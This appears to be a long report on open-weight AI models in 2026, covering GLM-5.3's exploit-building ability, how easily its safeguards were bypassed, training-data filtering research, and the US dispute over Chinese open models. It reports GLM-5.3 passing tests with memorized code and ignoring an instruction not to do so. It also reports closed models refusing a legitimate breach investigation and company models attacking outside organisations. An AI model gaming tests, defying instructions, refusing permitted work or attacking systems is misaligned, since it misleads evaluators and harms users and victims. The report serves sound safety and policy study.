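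Other testers have since confirmed part of Z.ai's account. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-step attacks based on real incidents. It completed three at least once, which AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes as Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach other machines and repaired its scripts when they failed.

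Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, GLM-5.3 had used code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what the researchers changed, but memorization doesn't help it find a flaw that was there from the start. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. This is also a concern for defenders, who might want to let the model work unsupervised on important systems.

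Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability puts GLM-5.3 lower than ExploitBench alone would suggest. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds it about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August, Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore be close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but not across the full range of hacking tasks.

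### How well the safeguards held

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

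Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that Anthropic found the smaller Flash model could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. It also reports that versions of the model with the safeguards removed were already circulating online. The failure rate hardly matters to someone who has such a copy. It is more useful for judging the protection on ordinary copies, including those that hosting providers run without adding their own filters.

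Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models that cost more than GLM-5.3, and evidence that open models are dangerous supports its decision to restrict Mythos. It also chose the attacks and had presumably prepared Claude for many like them, so the comparison may be biased in Claude's favor.

Government testing supports Anthropic's findings on capability. In an assessment published on 17 September, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions more generally.

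The most detailed government evidence on safeguards concerns GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers for its July report. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious questions about hacking but none of ten exploit-building tasks, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop such work in the joint British and American test either, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attacks. None of these testers appears from the reports to sell a competing model, and their results make Anthropic's finding of weak safeguards easier to believe.

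A model that refused all such tasks would also be less useful for defence. Security teams build exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real and show how urgently it needs fixing. The developer of a closed model can allow this work for users whose identity it has verified. People who download the weights can run the model without that check, so it will either refuse defenders along with attackers or help both.

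### From a flaw to an attack or a repair

A capable model can help both attackers and defenders, but they need it for different steps.

| Attackers need to | Defenders need to |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw, or learn about one from a published fix | Find a flaw and confirm that it is real |
| Build a working exploit | Write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else |
| Find victims who use the faulty software | Publish an update |
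| Deliver the exploit without being noticed | Get users to install the update |
| Move through the network to something valuable | Detect intruders who got in anyway |

Defenders have an advantage at the first step when they own the software. A company can scan its code before selling it, so attackers never see the flaws it finds. But defenders have to deal with every serious report, while attackers need only one flaw that works. If most crashes turn out to be harmless, as they did in CyberGym, volunteers who maintain free software may spend more time sorting reports than fixing flaws.

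GLM-5.3 improved most at building exploits, a skill more valuable to attackers than to defenders because defenders can often fix a flaw without building a full exploit for it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch on 17 August and warned that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so his warning warrants the same caution as Anthropic's, but the ExploitBench scores support it.

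Publishing a fix can help attackers. Developers of open-source software usually work in public, so a fix may appear in the source code before ordinary users receive the update. An attacker can read the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested this with Firefox. GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have had to click only once.

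Mythos Preview can do this too. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These counts aren't directly comparable with the six Firefox releases in Lee's test, because the researchers chose different fixes and set-ups. But in April only Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos Preview, and by September anyone with a suitable server could do similar work on Firefox with GLM-5.3.

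Writing exploits used to take scarce expertise, which gave users some time to install updates. Anthropic concludes that this obstacle has largely disappeared, though attackers still need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks open models will help with those steps too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds criminal groups back, so it would take a private agent that can help with many tasks to change their work. He imagines criminals supervising teams of agents that break into a network, stay there and spread with little human attention. Irregular's three successes suggest that GLM-5.3 can do some of this, at least in a simulation.

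Attackers probably gain more from GLM-5.3 than defenders in the short run. A model can build an exploit long before everyone has installed the fix, and some people never will. A browser that updates itself may leave its users exposed for only a few days, but a factory may run the same control software for ten years because stopping the machines to replace it is expensive. Over a longer period, developers could gain more if they use these models to remove flaws before releasing their software and to ship fixes sooner after publishing them, though this would do little for factories that rarely update.

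### Reported uses by defenders and attackers

The best-known case of defensive use is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the company investigated with GLM-5.2 after American closed models refused to help. Such refusals are an understandable mistake, because records of a break-in are full of the attacker's commands, and a filter can misclassify them as preparation for another attack. But Hugging Face used the older model, so that kind of work did not require publishing the much stronger GLM-5.3.

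Cost also matters for routine defence, although cheaper models save criminals money too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. On Artificial Analysis' general tests, GLM-5.3 at its highest setting cost $0.68 per task and Anthropic's Opus 5 cost $2.34. If a security team's tasks cost the same as those in the tests, $10,000 would cover about 14,700 tasks with GLM-5.3 or 4,300 with Opus 5.

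There is less evidence of attacks. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report on their findings does not name the model behind the agents or say that the attackers were criminals. GLM-5.3's weights were also not yet public. The attack therefore shows that people were already using open tools this way, but not that GLM-5.3 made anything worse.

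Misuse of open models is also harder to document. Criminals and spies who used Claude sent their requests through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic was able to report on them. Z.ai has no such records when an attacker runs GLM-5.3 privately, and investigators may find only an exploit that doesn't show which model wrote it. Finding few confirmed cases in the first few months would therefore be weak evidence that the release was safe.

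### What two weeks could achieve

The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to look for problems serious enough to stop the release, since the company could not take the weights back once they were public. It also gave Z.ai time to improve the filters on its own servers, and the owners of faulty software a little more time to fix it. However, Z.ai had named an approximate release date before finishing its tests, which suggests that it did not expect the results to change its mind.

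Two weeks was too short for most repairs. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw, and Z.ai had just announced more than 2,400 flaws. It may have told maintainers about many of them earlier, but other people could use GLM-5.3 to find flaws that Z.ai and its partners had missed. The extra work on safeguards did not achieve much either, judging by Anthropic's results a month later.

Z.ai also seems to have made the delay less effective. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash were already available while those of the full model were still due. If Anthropic's $20.40 attack on Chrome is typical of what Flash can do, people could download a model capable of serious attacks before the two weeks were over. The article also lists the full model as available to ordinary subscribers, though Z.ai had at first limited it to selected partners.

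Z.ai could have tied the release to repairs instead of a date, for example by waiting until the owners of the most widely used programs had fixed the serious flaws it reported and most users had installed the updates. That might have taken months, and another developer might have published a similar model first.

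## Deep Ignorance: training a model without dangerous knowledge

Because users can remove an open model's refusals, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried a different safeguard in a 2025 experiment called Deep Ignorance. They removed dangerous material from the training data so that the models would not learn it. The filtered models knew less about biological threats, did about as well as unfiltered models on general tests, and withstood far more fine-tuning meant to teach them the dangerous material than models with earlier safeguards did. But the models were small, and filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that appears in its input.

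### How the filter worked

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked with biology related to weapons but harmless enough to study openly. They wanted to keep documents about it out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows.

The first step was to build a list of technical terms. A language model processed about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects and picked out terms that rarely appear elsewhere. After some checks, 6,178 terms remained. A program then searched the 410 million documents in the main training set and flagged the 8.4% that contained at least two of the terms. In a trial, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

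In the second step, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples checked each flagged document so that harmless ones could go back into the training set.

The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the second step and removed every document the list had flagged. The weak filter did the same for most of the training but used both steps in the final stage, where it removed 5% of the documents instead of 9.4%.

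Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, even with both steps applied to all the data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

### What the filtered models knew

To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

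| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice (guessing gives 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, answers judged separately (guessing gives 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version of the test. On the ordinary version, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so they still had some of the dangerous knowledge, though part of that remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering reduced their general knowledge only slightly, if at all.

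Anthropic got a similar result in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and left its useful abilities intact.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

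O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, with the model reading a small batch of text and adjusting its weights in each step. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, but the filtering held up under the same test.

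Removing a model's refusals makes everything it has learned available at once. If it never learned the dangerous facts, examples of compliance do not help, and someone has to train it on a large amount of accurate text about the subject. Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

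The protection therefore depends on how hard the text is to get. Computing is hardly an obstacle, since the 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. But the question set and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they cover fairly harmless subjects. O'Brien and colleagues expect material on real weapons to be harder to assemble, though they did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

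Filtering does not work for every kind of bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering helps only where the harm requires precise knowledge, which insulting someone does not.

### Reading instead of remembering

The researchers also gave the models 1,000 questions along with the scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, made the models worse at using such text by scrambling how they process it. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined their attacks.

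In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* treated this as a limited problem, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the paper, has since changed his mind. In a post, O'Brien (2026) writes that he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments, even though he knows how to code. By the same logic, someone with a pile of papers could gain a lot from an agent that works through them all and plans the next step. He now worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture", and he thinks filtering alone is not enough for open models.

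The other big uncertainty is whether filtering would work as well on a much larger model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the multiple-choice questions, against 65% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger. A more capable model might infer some of the missing material, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, or learn it from the few documents that a filter misses.

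The evidence for filtering is less encouraging in models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well one such model, Evo 2, would have done without the filter, so the filter's effect is hard to judge.

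### Does filtering improve with size?

The main follow-up studies of 2026 trained smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but they covered many sizes, which shows a trend as models grow. They mostly used ordinary subjects, such as medicine, as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data, rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better for larger models.

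In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained their models to be worse at predicting them, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. A model of about one billion weights trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million for a model with filtering alone.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference probably comes partly from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can improve at this just by picking up their style. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked factual questions. The studies also used different models and covered different subjects. Until someone runs both tests on the same large model, a claim that a filter "withstood" a certain amount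 of fine-tuning is weak evidence of how long it would hold up in practice.

### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering also removes knowledge that people such as vaccine researchers need. A developer could train a second model for them on the full data, but training a large model twice is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a study by AE Studio and Anthropic.

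Researchers added small modules to each layer of a model, one for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. When the model trained on a virology paper, the virology module always learned from it, while the shared part of the model did so only about half the time. The shared part also learned from general text. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ended up in the modules, and deleting a module removed much of the model's knowledge of its subject.

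In tests on models with 800 million weights, this worked about as well as training separate filtered models and used a fifth of the computing power. It also worked better than filtering when half of the training documents had no subject label. Without its module, the model was only as good at the missing subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on that subject.

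A developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and give vetted users the full model. People who download the public version would have no hidden module to switch back on. Anthropic cited the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

The evidence is still early. The largest model had five billion weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text instead of what it could do. They tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, which they describe as modelling a limited adversary. They don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

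### Other safeguards

Casper and colleagues review other ways to protect a model whose weights are public, or partly public.

| Method | How it works | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Further training suppresses a subject in a finished model | Outside testers have undone the best versions within several hundred steps, and many within dozens |
| False information | The model trains on incorrect documents about a subject | No clear gain over filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and sometimes a worse result |
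| Split model | The developer publishes part of the model and runs the rest itself | Slower to use, and nobody knows how hard the missing part of a large model is to reconstruct |
| Hardware locks | The model runs only on approved machines | Needs special equipment |
| Encrypted weights | Users need the developer's help to run the model | Practical only for models with tens of millions of weights |
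| Watermarks | Hidden marks help investigators identify a model | Does not prevent misuse, and ordinary changes to a model can erase the marks |

Users can't run split, locked or encrypted models independently, so these are not open-weight models in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues see them as possible steps before a full release. Among methods that give users the whole model, changing what it learns during pretraining has worked best so far.

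### Hacking and programming

Much of the biology that worries researchers consists of findings in specific papers, which a filter can look for. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out. Someone who understands how a program handles memory can fix a flaw or exploit it. Mythos Preview reportedly became good at hacking without special training. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

Moonshot has made the most prominent attempt so far. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and practice tasks, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

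The measures had a modest effect. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without them, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The model with the measures still beat its predecessor. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak" and said one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of using safety as publicity.

The timing of the filtering may be one reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training. If so, Moonshot could filter only the later training, and the model would keep whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Leaving out security tasks at that stage may still help, since GLM-5.3 gained much of its hacking skill from such tasks. But anyone with enough money and expertise could train the published weights on them.

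### Which developers filter their data

Casper and colleagues checked the reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Some of the six mentioned it only for later stages of training, where it probably gives less lasting protection. The reports for DeepSeek R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 did not mention it, though their developers may have filtered data without reporting it. Z.ai published no safety framework for the later GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

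Including Moonshot, at least seven developers of well-known open models had reported some form of safety filtering by late 2026. It is hard to tell how much the filtering achieved. EleutherAI complained in its 2025 summary of *Deep Ignorance* that none of the companies explained how they filtered, how much they removed or what difference it made. Moonshot did at least publish a score with and without its measures. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers found the filtering for gpt-oss ineffective. O'Brien thinks developers of open models are "only now barely investing" in filtering, which he considers the simplest method, and have neglected research into stronger methods.

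## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, senior US officials considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. They were reacting to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot announced on 16 July. It cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Much of the American AI industry objected to a ban, and by late November the government had not imposed one. The dispute soon widened to whether publishing the weights of powerful models makes people safer.

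### From Kimi K3 to the August framework

The idea of a ban predated Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that the administration considered four measures in 2025: putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist; issuing a security warning about them; using supply-chain rules against their models; and making American hosts liable for security breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation stopped all four. In June 2026, a panel from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

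After K3 came out, Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again, partly because some officials who had opposed restrictions had left. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that officials also discussed barring US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

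On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter against restrictions, signed by 25 parties including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July. Moonshot released K3's weights the same day, so any later ban would have come after people had downloaded them.

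The White House then put no restrictions on open models. On 4 August it showed developers a framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which developers submit voluntarily. Open models could come under review later if their abilities increase sharply. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text also rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed-model companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

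### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) does not mention China, but it names three benefits of open weights. Startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Developers, cloud companies and chip makers face more competition. Customers keep control of their data and do not depend on one supplier. The signers ask the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

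Amodei accepts much of this, and in Anthropic's reply he calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one trained secretly for an army. He also fears misuse by criminals and terrorists, and thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in that respect.

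| Question | The letter's signers | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Do open weights widen access and competition? | Yes | Yes, though he limits the point about competition to "some use cases" |
| Does openness make AI safer? | It may be one of the most important ways to do so | Unknown, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| Who gains more, attackers or defenders? | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Possibly attackers, especially in biology |
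| Should tests be mandatory? | They favour testing but do not ask for a mandate | Yes, before release, for all sufficiently capable models |
| Should China get powerful US chips? | Not discussed | No |

Amodei and the signers are closer on safety than their exchange suggests. Amodei rejects the claim that openness "necessarily" helps, but the signers wrote only that it "may", and they did not claim that defenders gain more than attackers. The two sides disagree more about what to do while the effect of openness on safety is unknown. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to show that a powerful model is safe before they release it.

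### Who gains from each position

Many of the letter's signers have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips that run them, Microsoft earns money from hosting them, and Meta publishes its own. Several other signers build products on open models or invest in companies that do. Anthropic sells closed models, and Kimi K3 put pressure on its prices. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, but they signed the letter, which did not oblige them to publish any weights.

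Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. According to the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security when they pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both statements could be true, because limits on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese rivals without banning their models. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Axios that he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

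These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show which claims are false. Amodei's opposition to a ban goes against Anthropic's interest because, as he acknowledges, a ban would protect American companies from competition. Nvidia would profit from open weights whether or not they made AI safer.

### Do open weights limit concentrated power?

Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". The June order that cut off Fable 5's customers worldwide supports his view, since nobody could cut off access to a downloaded model in the same way. Kahn reports that the British government has since begun to assess how losing American models would affect the country.

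Amodei replies that AI concentrates power mainly because it takes so much computing, and that open models need computing too. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 needs at least twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $530,000 a year at $3 per chip per hour. A large university could afford that, and many smaller users can share a copy through a hosting provider, but far fewer organisations could afford to train a successor.

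Open weights limit the power to cut people off from a model they already use, but they do much less to limit a developer's control over what it releases next. Alibaba and Meta each stopped publishing their best models for a time, and people who had built products on the earlier ones could only keep using them or switch to another developer's.

### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

The signers argue that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Two examples emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic then reported that its own had attacked three organisations. According to Just Security, neither company noticed the attacks until days or weeks afterwards.

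Publishing the weights would not have revealed those attacks, though, because the evidence was in the companies' logs. Requiring companies to report such incidents would help more. Access to the weights is more useful for other work, such as the US government's tests of GLM-5.2 and the independent safety research on DeepSeek R1.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws. If someone reports a way around K3's refusals, Moonshot can train a better version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 465* that most AI safety policy assumes a small number of companies can filter requests and check who their customers are. Outside scrutiny does not restore that control, and mostly helps researchers make the next model safer.

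### Does biology favour attackers?

Amodei worries that a very capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated covid-19 vaccines. Software is easier to repair because a developer's fix can be copied to a million computers for almost nothing, although many owners are slow to install it. With a vaccine, someone has to manufacture, transport and inject every dose while people keep falling ill.

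The signers do not discuss biology. Their rule of acting on demonstrated harms works well for spam, which does damage gradually and leaves time to respond, but badly for a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be the deaths of many people.

But an attacker needs more than a model's advice. Even OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and suppliers can screen orders for the most dangerous ones. These obstacles make current models less dangerous than their test scores suggest, though better models may help people overcome some of them.

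Developers may also be able to keep such knowledge out of open models by filtering the training data or using removable modules, which Amodei mentions as promising. His argument is therefore a good reason to test open models for biological risk, but a weaker reason to keep powerful weights closed in general.

### Would mandatory tests amount to a ban?

Amodei wants developers to test any sufficiently capable model for hacking, biological and alignment risks before releasing it. Sacks calls an agency for such testing "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He expects models to wait in long queues for approval while China adopts no such constraints. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to restrict everything that makes open models good.

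The same test can be much harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one. Muse Spark needed safeguards to earn Meta's "moderate or lower" rating, and some of them worked only on Meta's servers. If a regulator had required a moderate rating, Meta could have offered the model in its app but might not have been allowed to publish the weights. So the critics are right that strict tests could ban open models above some level of ability, even without a rule about openness.

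How much this matters depends on where regulators set that level. Amodei would exempt less capable models completely, and he told his critics in August that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban but sees no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison makes mandatory testing seem a little less burdensome than it is, since a restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen. A developer whose weights are too dangerous to publish may have to remove some of the model's abilities, and nobody has a reliable way to remove its hacking ability.

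Amodei does not propose a pass mark in his reply, so neither side can show how many open models the tests would stop. American tests also would not prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, so he concludes that testing has to be global. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

### The distillation accusations

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The accusations are that companies secretly distilled a competitor's closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers, which spread the requests over many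 accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress in February, and that Google had reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model.

| Company Anthropic accused | Exchanges with Claude | Text obtained, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange |
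|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 26 billion tokens |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 billion tokens |

Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February report using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic described it without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

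Less public evidence supports Kratsios's accusation about Kimi K3. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and that the platform let it switch between several ways of accessing them. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he did not explain how the government knew this.

Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other companies' models. The claim about Fable 5 is also less plausible because Fable 5 had been available for only about three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3. Lambert, quoted by Just Security, concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". But Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

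In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese government replied that the American claims had no evidence or legal basis. It added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one has, since Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. But Kimi K2.5 is an open model, so the company did not need false accounts to use it.

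Masnick goes further, arguing that distillation is a form of learning, much like training a model on books. He considers Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because the company paid a large settlement over pirated books. If he is right, training on Claude's answers is not theft, but Anthropic could still object to the fraudulent accounts and the broken terms of service. Just Security suggests that a company with such a complaint should take it to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can bar products from the American market if they infringe trade secrets. Anthropic would have to prove its case there, which a blacklist would not require.

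### How much distillation can explain

Distillation cannot have supplied most of the knowledge in Kimi K3. Under the assumption in the table, Moonshot had collected 6.8 billion tokens by February. That is just over 1% of the text used to train the small models in *Deep Ignorance*, and developers train large models on many trillions of tokens.

Claude's output could still have helped a great deal in the later stages of training, where a model learns to work through tasks. Anthropic says the companies concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. It also says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that companies which distil Claude sometimes use it to write practice tasks. A model can attempt one good task many times, so the text is more useful than its volume suggests.

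Amodei claims that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who signed the letter and runs the model-ranking site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the view that Chinese models advance only by learning from American ones. K3 led Arena's coding ranking, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. That is some evidence of independent skill, although a distilled model can beat its teacher on a particular test after further training.

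Better evidence may come from Anthropic's efforts to stop distillation. In October it restricted changes to conversation history, limited what older models could see of newer models' reasoning, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that these measures let people extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text. If distillation is as important as Anthropic claims, Chinese developers should fall further behind.

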